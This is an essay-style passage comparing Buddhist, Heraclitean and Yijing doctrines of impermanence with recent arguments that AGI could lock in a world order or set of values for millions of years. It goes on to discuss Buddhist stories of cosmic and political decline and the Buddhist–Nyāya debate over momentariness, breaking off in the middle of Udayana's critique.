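# Impermanence and the Idea of a Permanent, Perfected World Order

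## What a permanent, perfected world order would be

A permanent, perfected world order is a hypothetical arrangement of human society that covers the whole world, leaves nothing to improve, and lasts. Philosophers and novelists have proposed candidates since Plato's *Republic*. The Buddha, the Greek philosopher Heraclitus and the compilers of the Chinese *Book of Changes* all appear to have held that no condition of the world is final, which seems to count against the idea. By contrast, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI would let people build institutions able to pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

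The Buddha taught in northern India in the fifth century BCE, around 450 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*. His discourses concern release from suffering, and his followers passed them on by recitation for several centuries before anyone wrote them down. A verse of the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of sayings, states the doctrine of impermanence (*anicca*) in three Pali words, which National Taiwan University translates as "all conditioned things are impermanent". A conditioned thing (*saṅkhāra*) is anything that exists because causes and conditions produced it and keep it going, so a world order would be one.

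Heraclitus lived around 500 BCE in Ephesus, a Greek city on the coast of what is now Turkey. His only book is lost except for more than a hundred fragments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heraclitus*, later readers credited him with the doctrine of flux, that things are always changing, but scholars dispute how far he meant it to go. He also wrote that the world-order always was, is and will be, so he did not deny every kind of permanence.

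The *Book of Changes*, or *Yijing*, is a Chinese divination manual that educated readers came to treat as philosophy. It consists of 64 hexagrams, short statements that tradition dates to the 11th century BCE, and commentaries from the 5th to the 2nd century BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy of Change (Yijing)*, these layers had come together by 135 BCE. Each hexagram is a figure of six lines, broken or unbroken, that diviners read as a type of situation. The last two are "Ferrying Complete" and "Ferrying Incomplete", in that order.

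The recent claim about AI depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define quite strictly as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. With AGI, they argue, an institution would no longer depend on human officials, who die, change their minds and want other things. It would still have to guard against value drift, which is unintended change over time in the aims of a person, institution or AI system. Learning from new experience might be enough to change an AI system's values if they are part of the same mix of habits and rules of thumb as the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be.

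Few regimes have kept their shape for long, which looks like a strong objection to the idea of a permanent world order. The philosopher William MacAskill responds to it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He grants that civilisation has been in constant flux but denies that it must stay that way. It could still settle, as a roulette ball settles in one slot after an unpredictable spin.

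A global government would also have no foreign rivals, which have brought down many states. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that its constitution could last an extremely long time for that reason, with AI helping to hold it in place. A single government is not strictly necessary, since two powers might bind themselves by a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce. These are arguments about what is possible. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution with bad or inflexible values could be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future, and they leave open whether anyone will build one.

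### How long, and how unchanging

"Permanent" can mean endless, very long-lasting, or unchanging for as long as the thing lasts. People easily confuse these meanings. In Sutta Friends' *SN 6.4 Baka Brahmā Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, a god named Baka declares his world permanent, stable, eternal and complete, and says that no liberation is superior to it. The Buddha tells him that he has mistaken a long life for an endless one. He calls Baka's remaining life short, though it will last a hundred thousand *nirabbudas*, each an enormous number in old Indian reckoning.

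In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, the Buddha's argument that there is no lasting self uses a much lower standard of permanence. Something need only last through several lives to count as permanent, and the body doesn't count because it lasts for only one. An institution that lasted ten million years would meet this standard, but not the one Baka failed to meet.

By a permanent order, writers on AI mostly mean a very long-lasting one. Finnveden and colleagues count a set of values as locked in even if its hold ends after a billion years. They say it could end through contact with a stronger alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources that the second law of thermodynamics predicts, or some physical upheaval of the whole universe. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks that expanding alien civilisations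 would compete with any Earth-born power within roughly a billion years, so that "forever just isn't at issue". These futurists more or less describe an order that lasts a billion years and then falls. Such an order is impermanent, so the Buddha could agree with them on this point.

Knowing that every order ends does not tell us how long one will last. Suppose constitution A has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing in any given year, and constitution B has a 1 in 10 million chance. If the yearly chance of collapse (the hazard rate) stays at *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. For any *h* above zero, this approaches zero as *t* grows, so both constitutions will almost surely collapse eventually. But A has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, while B has a 99.99% chance. A's expected life is 100 years and B's is 10 million years.

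If a constitution's annual risk of collapse kept falling fast enough, the constitution would have a real chance of lasting forever. Anyone who holds that all conditioned things end must deny that this could happen. But that denial concerns only the infinite long run, so a planner who cares about the next million years could accept it without changing any plans.

Ending also differs from changing. A chess club can dissolve after fifty years with all its founding rules intact, or rewrite a rule every winter and go on meeting. The Buddha makes this distinction in the early discourse *Fabricated* (another translation of "conditioned"), where he names three marks of a conditioned thing: one can discern its arising, its passing away, and its alteration while it stays. On this view, a lasting order would change even while its designer managed to put off its end. How much that matters depends on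 which parts of the order the designer wanted to keep.

### What might stay fixed

The most literal kind of permanence is a society whose arrangements never change. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an institution halts all technological progress and social change, so that it never faces a situation to which its original values don't clearly apply. They are especially confident that people could keep a civilisation stable on Earth for millions of years, because they could do so even if it stagnated completely. But a society frozen too early could never leave Earth, and so would perish with it.

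An order with fixed values keeps its aims but can change its arrangements. One example is an institution that makes sure people go on revering a particular religion. Such an order could replace a king with a parliament, or stone temples with orbiting ones, as long as the reverence continued, and over a million years everything else about it might change beyond recognition.

A fixed rule for change requires even less to stay the same. Only the procedure is permanent, and the society may use it to revise both its arrangements and its aims. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to withstand everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. After ten thousand years of voting, its citizens might share no laws or ideals with the founders, but the founders would still have achieved their aim because the procedure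 had survived.

The borders between these designs are not sharp. MacAskill counts as values those that "contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time", so a fixed rule for change is one sort of fixed value. Keeping the designs apart is still useful, because the same event can be a failure under one and a success under another. If a society votes to abandon its founding religion, an order built to preserve the religion has suffered value drift, while an order built to preserve voting has worked as intended. MacAskill's own leading example, a dominant power that gives an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution forever, could fall anywhere on this range, depending on which offices, aims and amendment procedures the drafters wrote into the constitution.

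"Lock-in", the usual term in this literature, is broader than permanence. A lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the forms some previously uncertain feature of the long-term future can take. Human extinction is a lock-in, even though no order survives it. So is the departure of many independent groups of settlers into space in different directions, if that makes worldwide coordination permanently impossible. MacAskill adds the question of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. The outcome could shape the very long run even if the victor's system of government later changed drastically. He also wants the term to cover a society trapped in a repeating pattern, such as boom and bust, even though almost everything in it keeps changing.

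Finnveden and colleagues deliberately defined lock-in by probability. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, which leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. A ruler with total power could alter society tomorrow but may never want to. Defining lock-in by what is likely to happen covers that case. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it also covers both a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains willing to reconsider. The difference between these matters greatly when judging whether an order is good.

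### What "perfected" adds

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls a thing "complete" in one sense if it lacks none of its parts, and in another if nothing of its kind can surpass it. His examples of the second sense are a doctor and a flute-player, but he adds that people also speak of a complete thief. A thing can therefore be excellent of its kind without being good. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, for example, might be unsurpassed as a dictatorship. Utopian writers who say that nothing could be better need the stronger claim that no society of any kind would be an improvement.

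"Nothing needs correcting" is a more modest standard. A bus timetable without errors needs no correction, although the town could still run a better bus service. Similarly, a society might contain no injustice and no avoidable misery and yet fall short of some richer one. But it is hard to say who would be competent to judge whether a society had met this standard. MacAskill imagines a dictatorship whose rulers design its citizens, mostly AI systems, to approve of the regime. Nobody there would ask for a correction, so the lack of complaints would not show that the society needed none.

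A perfected order might also be the one best suited to present conditions. In the *Politics* (IntraText translation), Aristotle wants the legislator to know both what is "best in the abstract" and what is best relative to circumstances. He then asks separately how a state, even one far from the best, "may be longest preserved". He evidently did not equate being good with being durable, though people readily do, as Baka's boast shows.

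An order that is perfect only for certain conditions stops being perfect when those conditions change. Laws that suit a farming people on a river plain may suit them badly once the river moves. A fixed state could stay best in this sense only if its rulers also kept the surrounding conditions from changing, and trying to do so would roughly amount to complete stagnation. An order with a fixed rule for change is more adaptable, because it can replace its laws while keeping the procedure for changing them.

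In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill points out that every generation has had members who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found them obviously wrong. He expects any utopia designed now to look abhorrent later. He prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen one. His provisional list of its features still includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, so he wants the means of steering society to be durable even though he has given up on a final design.

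The old doctrines and the recent claim about AI therefore overlap less than the words "permanent" and "impermanent" suggest, and three questions remain.

1. Is a permanent, perfected order a coherent aim? A long-lasting rule for change that needs no correction is at least not an obvious contradiction. A fixed state that stays best under whatever conditions arise looks much closer to one.
2. Do the doctrines say more than science does? Physicists already expect usable energy to run out, and historians can list any number of fallen regimes. If the Buddha, Heraclitus and the *Yijing* commentators add only that nothing lasts forever, they add little.
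3. Does impermanence give a designer any reason to act differently? Engineers know that every bridge will come down one day, and they build bridges anyway, with a schedule for repairs. It may be that designers of a world order should reason in the same way, or that something about an order meant for everyone, for millions of years, makes the comparison fail.

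## Early Buddhism on why every built order ends

Verse 277 of the *Dhammapada* calls all conditioned things impermanent. They are impermanent because they depend on causes, and a thing ceases when its causes do, as a lamp goes out when its oil runs dry. Gokhale (2021), in *Buddhist Approaches to Impermanence*, gives the basic rule of early Buddhism as whatever has an origin has an end. The causes are impermanent too. *The Three Basic Facts of Existence I* (Nyanaponika, Piyadassi et al., 1981) quotes a discourse in which the Buddha asks how things that arise from impermanent causes could be permanent.

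He expects the answer that they couldn't, but this doesn't follow from the premise alone. Every singer in a choir will die, yet a choir that keeps recruiting can outlive them all. A state can likewise replace its officials, grain stores and walls as they wear out. To show that the choir must end, one has to add that some day it will find no more singers. The doctrine of impermanence makes this further claim, because it covers the supply of replacements too, but watching individual things end, such as lamps going out, can't establish it.

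### From impermanent to not-self

In the discourse on not-self (*Connected Discourses* 22.59), the Buddha questions his first five followers about the five aggregates, the components into which he divides a person: body, feeling, perception, mental formations and consciousness. They agree that each is impermanent and that whatever is impermanent is unsatisfactory (*dukkha*, often translated "suffering"). They also agree that it isn't fitting to regard something impermanent, unsatisfactory and liable to change as "mine", "I" or "my self".

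The first step rests mostly on observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Buddha counts mental states as impermanent because each lasts only as long as the contact between a sense and its object that produced it. People can check this for themselves, as they can with the body. But no one can check every case, so the general doctrine, which the *Dhammapada* verse expresses with the word "all", goes well beyond what anyone has observed.

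The step from "impermanent" to "unsatisfactory" is an evaluation. A toothache is better for being brief, and people don't think less of a harvest festival because it ends. In the preface to their collection, Nyanaponika and colleagues point out that lifeless things are impermanent and without self but do not suffer, although they can make living beings suffer, as when someone loses property. On that account, a fallen empire is unsatisfactory only for the people who relied on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that so many people rely on things in this way because they enjoy events partly as episodes in an open-ended story, and that realising everything ends, themselves included, undermines that enjoyment. This psychological claim is probably truer of a founder who wants an everlasting dynasty than of someone who wants a good festival.

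The step to not-self combines a definition with advice. By definition, a self would have to last. A second argument in the same discourse adds that a self would have to be under control, so one could never want it changed. But people can want any of the five aggregates changed, so none of them is a self. The advice is to stop treating such things as "mine". A king could accept that his laws will lapse and still take pride in them as his own. Only the first step bears on whether an order can last. The other two concern whether anyone should base their happiness or identity on it.

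The *Dhammapada* covers the same three points in verses 277 to 279. Gokhale reports that the first two verses call all *conditioned* things impermanent and unsatisfactory, while the third calls *all* things not-self. Buddhist commentators traditionally explain the wider term as including nirvana, the end of craving and suffering. Nirvana is neither impermanent nor unsatisfactory, but it is still not a self.

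### Worlds and cities that vanish

The Buddha applies the doctrine to the whole world in *The Seven Suns*, in the *Numbered Discourses*. First the rain fails for hundreds of thousands of years and the plants die. A second sun appears and dries up the streams. A third dries the Ganges and the other great rivers, and a fourth dries the lakes that feed them. Under the fifth, the ocean shrinks until there isn't enough water to wet a toe. The sixth makes the earth smoke like a potter's kiln. The seventh burns up the earth and Sineru, a mountain 84,000 leagues high, leaving no ash. The wind carries the flames as far as the realm of the Brahmā gods, of whom Baka was one.

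This discourse supplies the premise that the choir argument lacked. A city that loses its stream could move to a river, and then to a lake, but each refuge fails in turn. The Buddha offers no evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and asks who would ever believe such a thing "except for one who has seen the truth". He mentions no wrongdoing that brings on the suns, which come after a very long time, whatever people do. He wants dispassion from his listeners, and in the Chinese version, Dharma Pearls' *Seven Suns*, he warns them that attachment to conditioned things will torment them.

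He then tells them about Sunetta, a teacher who lived long ago. Sunetta developed love for seven years and then did not return to this world for seven aeons, while the cosmos contracted and expanded again. New worlds follow the fire, so it is evidently not a final end. Sunetta was lord of the gods thirty-six times and many hundreds of times a wheel-turning king (*cakkavatti*), a ruler who wins the whole earth without violence and governs it justly. Yet he remained subject to rebirth, old age and death. The Buddha makes a similar point in *The Emperor*, where a wheel-turning ruler goes to heaven when he dies but could still be reborn in hell afterwards. Even an ideal world government would therefore leave the basic problem of Buddhism unsolved for its ruler.

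Another such king appears in the discourse on Mahāsudassana, which Walshe's *Long Discourses of the Buddha* subtitles "A King's Renunciation". The Buddha is about to die in Kusinārā, a small town of mud-walled houses, and his attendant Ānanda begs him to die somewhere grander. The Buddha replies that Kusinārā was once Kusāvatī, a royal capital twelve leagues long and seven wide, with seven walls of gold, silver and precious stones. Its king, Mahāsudassana, gave food, clothing and money to anyone who needed them. When he lay dying, his queen reminded him of his 84,000 cities and urged him to want to live. He asked her to tell him instead that people must part from everything they love, and that dying full of longing is painful.

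The Buddha then reveals that he was that king in an earlier life, and tells Ānanda to see how all those conditioned things have passed away. He mentions no invasion and no bad successor. Mahāsudassana ruled well, looked after the poor and died at peace, yet his capital still dwindled to a country town. From this story and the seven suns alone, one could fairly conclude that early Buddhists thought every order decayed regardless of how people ran it.

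### Decay that follows neglect

In the discourse on the wheel-turning kings (the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta* in Pali), decline has a human cause. Bretfeld (2025), in *The Dīgha Nikāya*, dates the discourse very broadly, between the 5th and the 1st century BCE. A golden wheel in the sky marks a rightful ruler. When it slips from its place, the king hands over the throne and becomes a wandering holy man, and seven days later the wheel vanishes. He tells his worried son that the wheel "is not an heirloom from your fathers", so the son has to earn it back by governing well.

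Seven kings in a row keep to the duties of the office, and the people prosper. The eighth follows his own ideas. When things go badly, his ministers teach him the duties, and he organises guards and protection but gives no property to the needy. Poverty spreads. A man steals because he has nothing to live on, and the king gives him enough to support his family and start a business. Other people hear of this and decide to steal too. To deter them, the king has the next thief beheaded in public. Robbers then get swords and start beheading their victims.

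Lying, slander, adultery and greed follow, and human life shortens at each stage, usually by half, from 80,000 years to 40,000, then 20,000, and eventually to 100 in the Buddha's time. The Buddha predicts that it will fall to ten years. People will then mistake one another for wild beasts and kill each other for seven days. A few will hide in forests and on mountains, rejoice afterwards to find one another alive, and agree to stop killing. Their children will live for twenty years, and lifespans will climb back to 80,000 as conduct improves. A wheel-turning king named Saṅkha will rule from Ketumatī, on the site of Benares, and the next Buddha, Metteyya (Maitreya in Sanskrit), will appear.

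Bretfeld takes the story's major point to be that political failure causes the moral decline, while the introduction to another translation, *The Wheel-turning Emperor*, emphasizes how people in general behave. The story supports both readings, because the king's omission sets off the decline, but the recovery begins among ordinary survivors who have no king to lead them. Bretfeld notes that the present Buddha's teaching will have vanished from the earth by then, so even the institution the Buddha founded to preserve it will have ended.

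The age of Metteyya is also imperfect. Three afflictions remain, which Walshe translates as greed, fasting and old age. King Saṅkha gives his palace away and leaves home to seek awakening, as earlier kings did. The Buddha doesn't claim that this good age will last, and his listeners had no reason to assume it would, since he had just described how a society whose people lived equally long collapsed.

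The story gives no reason for the eighth king's failure. But each king must train an heir, and each heir must choose to do the work, so an unbroken run of good kings becomes less likely with every reign. If each heir had a one-in-eight chance of neglecting his duties, an average of seven good reigns would come before the first bad one. Better education might lengthen the run, but no number of good kings guarantees that the next will be good. The AI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have no mortal rulers to replace, so the story of the kings gives little reason to expect its fall, though the seven suns would still burn it along with everything else.

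The purpose of the discourse may explain why it concentrates on faults that a ruler can correct. In *Cakka,vatti Sīha,nāda Sutta*, Tan (2008) thinks the discourse probably dates from the time of Asoka, the Indian emperor of the 3rd century BCE, and that monks composed it as a sort of memorandum on good government. Advisers who wanted a king to feed the poor would be unlikely to tell him that doing so made no difference. Tan also leaves open whether the eighth king's reforms came too late or did not go far enough, which matters to anyone hoping to repair a failing order.

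*Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King* (Anālayo, 2014) translates a Chinese version in which the old king adds an instruction not to change the country's ancient customs. Anālayo points out that the two parallel versions lack this warning. Whoever included it evidently thought that a kingdom lasts longer when its ruler leaves old customs alone, though someone who believed that everything changes might be expected to recommend constant reform.

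### The Vajjian republic

The Buddha gives similar advice about a real state in the long discourse on his last months, number 16 in Walshe's collection. The Vajjians were a confederacy of clans north of the Ganges who governed themselves through assemblies. Ajātasattu, king of neighbouring Magadha, planned to destroy them and sent his minister Vassakāra to find out what the Buddha thought of his chances. The Buddha replied by asking Ānanda whether the Vajjians still did seven things, and said that they would prosper and not decline for as long as they did them:

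1. hold full and frequent assemblies;
2. meet, disperse and do their business in harmony;
3. follow their established laws, without adding new ones or abolishing old ones;
4. honour their elders and listen to them;
5. refrain from abducting women and girls;
6. maintain their shrines and the offerings due to them;
7. protect holy men, so that these will come to live among them and stay.

Most of these are habits that citizens must keep up. Regular assemblies suggest a fixed rule for change, but the third condition almost rules out new legislation, which favours a fixed state. Vassakāra concluded that Magadha could not beat the Vajjians in battle and would have to use diplomacy or set them against one another. According to the later Pali commentary, he went to live among them and spent three years spreading distrust, after which Ajātasattu took their city without a fight.

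The Buddha's promise to the Vajjians is conditional, so it is consistent with the doctrine that all conditioned things end. "They will not decline while they keep the seven conditions" and "they will decline one day" are both true if one day they stop keeping them. A citizen can learn from the first statement what to look after, but the second gives no date for the decline. In these stories, conduct seems largely to decide how long a good order lasts and how badly it ends, but the end comes sooner or later. The seven suns make that end certain, and the claim that they will appear rests on the Buddha's authority.

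### Steven Collins on the ideal societies

The most extensive modern study of these stories is a 1998 book by Steven Collins, a scholar of Pali Buddhism at the University of Chicago. In *Introduction to part 2*, Collins (1998) uses five categories from the historian J. C. Davis to sort the ideal societies. The Land of Cockaigne has enough to satisfy every appetite. Arcadia has natural plenty and people with modest wants. The perfect moral commonwealth keeps ordinary institutions but has virtuous members. The millennium arrives through some outside power. Utopia, in Davis's narrow sense, relies on laws and organisation to restrain people who remain as flawed as ever.

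Collins discusses the rule of the wheel-turning kings as a possible example of a perfect moral commonwealth. McDermott's review of Collins's book, also titled *Nirvana and Other Buddhist Felicities*, quotes his view that it is the nearest thing to a social utopia in the Pali texts, because such a king "maximizes mundane felicity for all" and gives some people the chance of nirvana. This classification exposes a limit in the argument from decline. The eighth king's story shows that a society that depends on virtue fails when virtue does, but the stories are much less informative about a society whose designers expected bad kings and planned for them.

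Collins also found comedy in these texts where other interpreters had not. In a passage that Tan quotes, he writes that the discourse on the wheel-turning kings presents life in time, good or bad, as "slightly absurd", and timeless nirvana as the only serious thing in the long run. On this reading, the exact lifespans, doubling and halving over thousands of years, help listeners stand back from history, and the good age under Metteyya would be part of the joke. Humor is hard to prove in a text this old, but the reading explains why King Saṅkha leaves the best society on earth.

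This reading is hard to reconcile with the practical advice about poverty, and Collins did not try to make everything agree. Loy (2000), in *Nirvana and other Buddhist Felicities*, another review of the book, quotes his denial that there is any single Buddhist view of society. In some texts all kings are bad, and in others people need them. Loy traces this to two uses of *dhamma*, the Buddhist word for both the teaching and what is right. One was an ethics of reciprocity that justified kings in using force, while the other condemned all violence, including punishment. A king who must keep order cannot fully satisfy both, so even the ideal monarchy contains a conflict that good management would not remove. Collins thought nirvana gave these stories a satisfying conclusion, but Loy objects that it ends the tensions without resolving them for everyone else.

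Collins also made clear that the ideal was far from real life. In the summary of his chapter on kingship, *The perfect moral commonwealth*, he borrows a description of premodern agrarian states in which the government taxes peasants, gives them little and fights other aristocrats for control of the land. Monks who told stories of a king who ruled without rod or sword were describing the opposite of the governments they knew.

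### Nirvana, the exception

In a passage of the *Udāna* (8.3), another early collection, the Buddha states that there is something unborn, unmade and unconditioned. He reasons that without it, there would be no escape from what is born, made and conditioned. The argument assumes that escape is possible, so it will not convince anyone who doubts that. But it shows how something could be exempt from impermanence without contradicting the universal claim, which covers only conditioned things.

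Scholars disagree about what kind of permanence this is. Collins, quoted by McDermott, says that Buddhist systematic thought treats nirvana as real and timeless, but neither a place within the universe nor the source of the world. Gokhale doubts that interpreting nirvana as a mystical reality beyond cause and effect captures its so-called permanence, and compares it with an idea from the Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika school of Hindu philosophy. When a pot breaks, its absence begins and never ends. The end of craving could be permanent in roughly this sense, although Buddhists, unlike the Hindu school, do not count an absence as a thing that exists.

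A society can't share in nirvana on either account. If nirvana is unconditioned, nothing that people build can belong to it, because making laws, growing food and raising children all depend on conditions. If nirvana is the permanent end of craving, a society can't maintain it while new members are being born. The Buddha taught that craving leads to rebirth, so each newborn brings craving back. If everyone everywhere became fully awakened, no one would be reborn, and society would eventually have no members. A good order can still make it easier for individuals to reach nirvana, as Saṅkha does once he has left the throne.

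### Permanence in the Mahāyāna

Some later Buddhists described lasting worlds more favorably. The scriptures of Mahāyāna, a broad movement that took shape around the start of the common era, describe pure lands, realms that buddhas establish for the benefit of others. In the best known, the western land of the Buddha Amitābha, nobody falls back into a bad rebirth and the inhabitants live for an immeasurable time. This land comes closer to a permanent, perfected order than anything in the early discourses. But it arose from the vows and long practice of the monk Dharmākara, who became Amitābha, so by the early definition it is conditioned. Its inhabitants are also there to become buddhas themselves. The *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka Sūtra* foretells that Amitābha will pass away and that Avalokiteśvara, the bodhisattva of compassion, will succeed him.

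The philosopher Nāgārjuna, writing around the 2nd century CE, questioned whether things can even be called impermanent. In verses that Gokhale translates, he argues that things are empty of any nature of their own and never truly arise, so they cannot truly cease. If it is an error to think impermanent things permanent, he asks, isn't it also an error to think empty things impermanent? Nāgārjuna also rejects permanence, so his argument doesn't support hopes of building an order that lasts forever.

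The Mahāyāna *Nirvana Sutra*, a different work from the early discourse about the Vajjians and the Buddha's death, goes furthest in its language about permanence. Early Buddhists listed four basic errors: seeing permanence in the impermanent, satisfaction in the unsatisfactory, a self in what is not self, and beauty in the repulsive. In the *Nirvana Sutra*, the Buddha uses almost the same four terms (permanence, bliss, self and purity) as true descriptions of nirvana and of a buddha's real nature, which he says all beings can realise. He still calls the conditioned world, which includes cities and kingdoms, impermanent.

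## The Buddhist argument that nothing lasts longer than a moment

In the early discourses, the Buddha allows that some things last for a while. In one that Nyanaponika and colleagues quote, he says that the body can continue for a hundred years or more, but the mind arises and ceases as one thing after another, day and night. Later Buddhist philosophers went much further with their theory of momentariness, which holds that a pot, a mountain or a city perishes the instant after it arises and a nearly identical one takes its place.

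They couldn't establish this by observation, since the replacements would follow one another too quickly for anyone to see. Observation also wouldn't persuade the philosophers of Nyāya, a Hindu school known for its logic, who believed in a permanent self, because nobody has ever watched a self end. *The Introductory Part of Udayana’s Critique of the Buddhist Doctrine of Momentariness* (Chakrabarti, 2022) explains that for any claim about "all" things, Nyāya philosophers wanted examples that both sides accepted, no agreed counterexamples, and a reason to think that denying the claim would lead to trouble. Listing things that have ended, such as dead kings and broken pots, provides only the examples.

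Buddhists also had a religious reason to argue this, because they thought that mistaken beliefs in permanence prolong suffering, as Hayashi (2013) notes in *Rehabilitating momentariness*. A proof that nothing can be permanent would rule out an eternal soul and an eternal God.

### Vasubandhu's argument from destruction

Vasubandhu, who lived in the 4th or 5th century CE, inherited the theory from Buddhist scholars who had defended it for centuries. His own proof starts from the nature of destruction. *Die Entwicklung des Kṣaṇikatvānumānam*, a German study of these proofs, quotes a translation of the passage, which one can set out in steps:

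1. Every conditioned thing perishes eventually.
2. Whatever has a cause is an effect, and only something real can be an effect.
3. The destruction of a thing is just its absence, and an absence is not something real.
4. So destruction has no cause, and a thing perishes by its own nature.
5. A thing has the same nature for as long as it exists.
6. So if it did not perish at once, it could not perish later either.
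7. Since it does perish, it perishes at once.

An obvious objection to step 4 is that dropping a pot can destroy it. The Buddhist answer is that a hammer causes potsherds but not the pot's absence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), this is perhaps defensible, because a mere absence may well be less real than a presence. But a sceptic can then say that everything perishes the way the pot does. The pot lasts until something turns it into sherds, and if nothing does, it could last for centuries. The entry describes the rest of the argument as a string of non sequiturs, which seems right.

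Step 6 doesn't follow even if all the earlier steps are true. An atom of uranium-238 decays without anything striking it, and its nature doesn't change with age, since its chance of decaying in the next year is the same whether it formed yesterday or before the Earth did. Yet about half of such atoms last more than four billion years. Vasubandhu assumed that a thing's nature must be either to perish now or never to perish, and overlooked the possibility that its nature gives it a small, constant chance of perishing.

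He had another reason for his conclusion, which doesn't depend on destruction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu* explains, he thought real change was logically impossible, because a thing that became different would have to differ from itself, which is absurd. What looks like change must therefore be one thing replacing another, and things that seem to change all the time must be replaced all the time. The ordinary reply is that a leaf that is green in June and red in October doesn't differ from itself, only from how it was.

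### Dharmakīrti's argument from existence

Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of the 6th or 7th century, used the argument from destruction too, but he also developed a better one. It starts from what it means to exist:

1. To exist is to have the power to produce effects.
2. Whatever produces effects does so either one after another or all at once.
3. An unchanging thing could not produce them one after another, because it would have the same power from the start, and nothing would hold the later effects back.
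4. It could not produce them all at once either, because it could not produce the same effects again a moment later, and a thing that had stopped producing would have changed.
5. So an unchanging thing produces nothing and does not exist.
6. Whatever exists is therefore different at every moment, and a different thing is a new thing.

The first step separates real things from fictions, such as the horns of a hare, which never do anything. The 8th-century philosopher Śāntarakṣita turned the argument against space, time and God, which his opponents considered real and permanent. In *The Tattvasangraha*, translated by Jha (1937), his commentator Kamalaśīla illustrates the second step with a jar. It holds wine and then water, but at a single moment it can both hold water and cause someone to see it. He thinks a thing can act only in these two ways, in succession or all at once. He also didn't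 expect much resistance to the fourth step. In a later passage that Jha translates, he points out that his opponents themselves said that a soul's pleasures and pains, and God's creations, come in succession.

Step 6 contains two assumptions. The first five steps rule out a thing that never changes, but they still allow a pot to stay exactly the same for a week and then change. To conclude that things change at every moment, Dharmakīrti needs every real thing to produce some new effect at every moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to assume this without stating it, and the differences would often be too subtle to notice.

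The other assumption, that a thing which changes in any respect is a new thing, is the same as Vasubandhu's denial of change. Both proofs depend mainly on it. Without it, Dharmakīrti has shown at most that everything active keeps changing. A Nyāya philosopher could accept that a pot's color or temperature keeps changing while insisting that the pot itself persists.

### The Nyāya objections

The simplest objection is that people recognise things they have seen before, such as a book they put on the table yesterday. *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux*, a 1935 study by Mookerjee, reports the Nyāya view that perception shows a seed to be the same thing over time, and that nothing counts against this evidence.

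Buddhists replied that recognition combines a memory of a past object with a perception of a present one, neither of which is a perception that the two are the same. *The Doctrine of Momentariness* gives their examples. People think they have the same hair and nails as before, although new growth has replaced what they cut off, and a candle flame looks like one thing although it is new at every moment. Chakrabarti explains that Nyāya philosophers had already conceded something similar, since they held that a pot in a fire is really a rapid succession of pots, even though it appears to last. These cases show that recognition can be mistaken, so it can't prove that the book has lasted, but they don't show that recognition is always mistaken.

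Nyāya philosophers also objected that if everything is momentary, no lasting observer could connect smoke with fire and learn from it. Ratnakīrti, an 11th-century Buddhist scholar, answered that each moment of knowledge contains the experience of the moment before. This seems adequate, since a new officer on each watch can learn from a ship's log what earlier officers saw.

Ratnakīrti also gave Dharmakīrti's argument its most developed form, using the example of a seed that sprouts in wet soil but not in the granary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, he assumed that we can know a thing has an ability only by observing the effect, and that this ability is part of what defines the thing. The seed in the granary shows no ability to sprout, so it must be a different thing from the seed in the soil. The same reasoning applies to any two moments of any object.

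An opponent could answer that the seed was able to sprout all along and only lacked water and soil. Śāntarakṣita considers this appeal to auxiliaries, or cooperating causes, in a verse that Jha translates. The reply in the *Tattvasangraha* is a dilemma. If an auxiliary changes the permanent thing itself, the thing isn't permanent. If the difference the auxiliary makes is something separate, that separate thing produces the effect, and the permanent thing isn't the cause. An opponent might say that the permanent thing is connected with its auxiliaries by its own nature. Kamalaśīla answers that the auxiliaries would then always have to be with it, as a chain comes along when someone drags the man tied to it.

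The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the second half of this dilemma with an analogy to epidemiology. An epidemiologist would tend to discount factors that had been constant for a long time before an outbreak and blame whatever was new. That is a good way to explain why the outbreak began when it did. But the population's lack of immunity may have been constant for decades, and without it there would have been no epidemic. A law against theft can likewise stay the same for a century while courts use it to convict different people each year. New thefts explain why the verdicts vary, but there would be no verdicts without the law. An unchanging thing can therefore contribute to a series of different effects, so step 3 of the argument looks doubtful.

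### Udayana's critique

Udayana, an 11th-century Nyāya philosopher, made the most thorough attack on the seed argument. Chakrabarti translates part of it. Udayana asks what "able" means and finds no meaning that supports the Buddhist argument.

- If "able" means "immediately followed by the effect", then "whatever is able produces its effect immediately" is true but empty, because it has the form "if p, then p".
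- If it means "accompanied by all the other necessary causes", everyone agrees that such a seed will sprout. The seed in the granary has no water or soil, so it doesn't.
- If it means "being a seed", the seed in the granary is just as able as the one in the field, and still doesn't sprout.
- If it means having some special property of being productive right now, nobody has ever observed such a property, and the Buddhist argument for it is circular.

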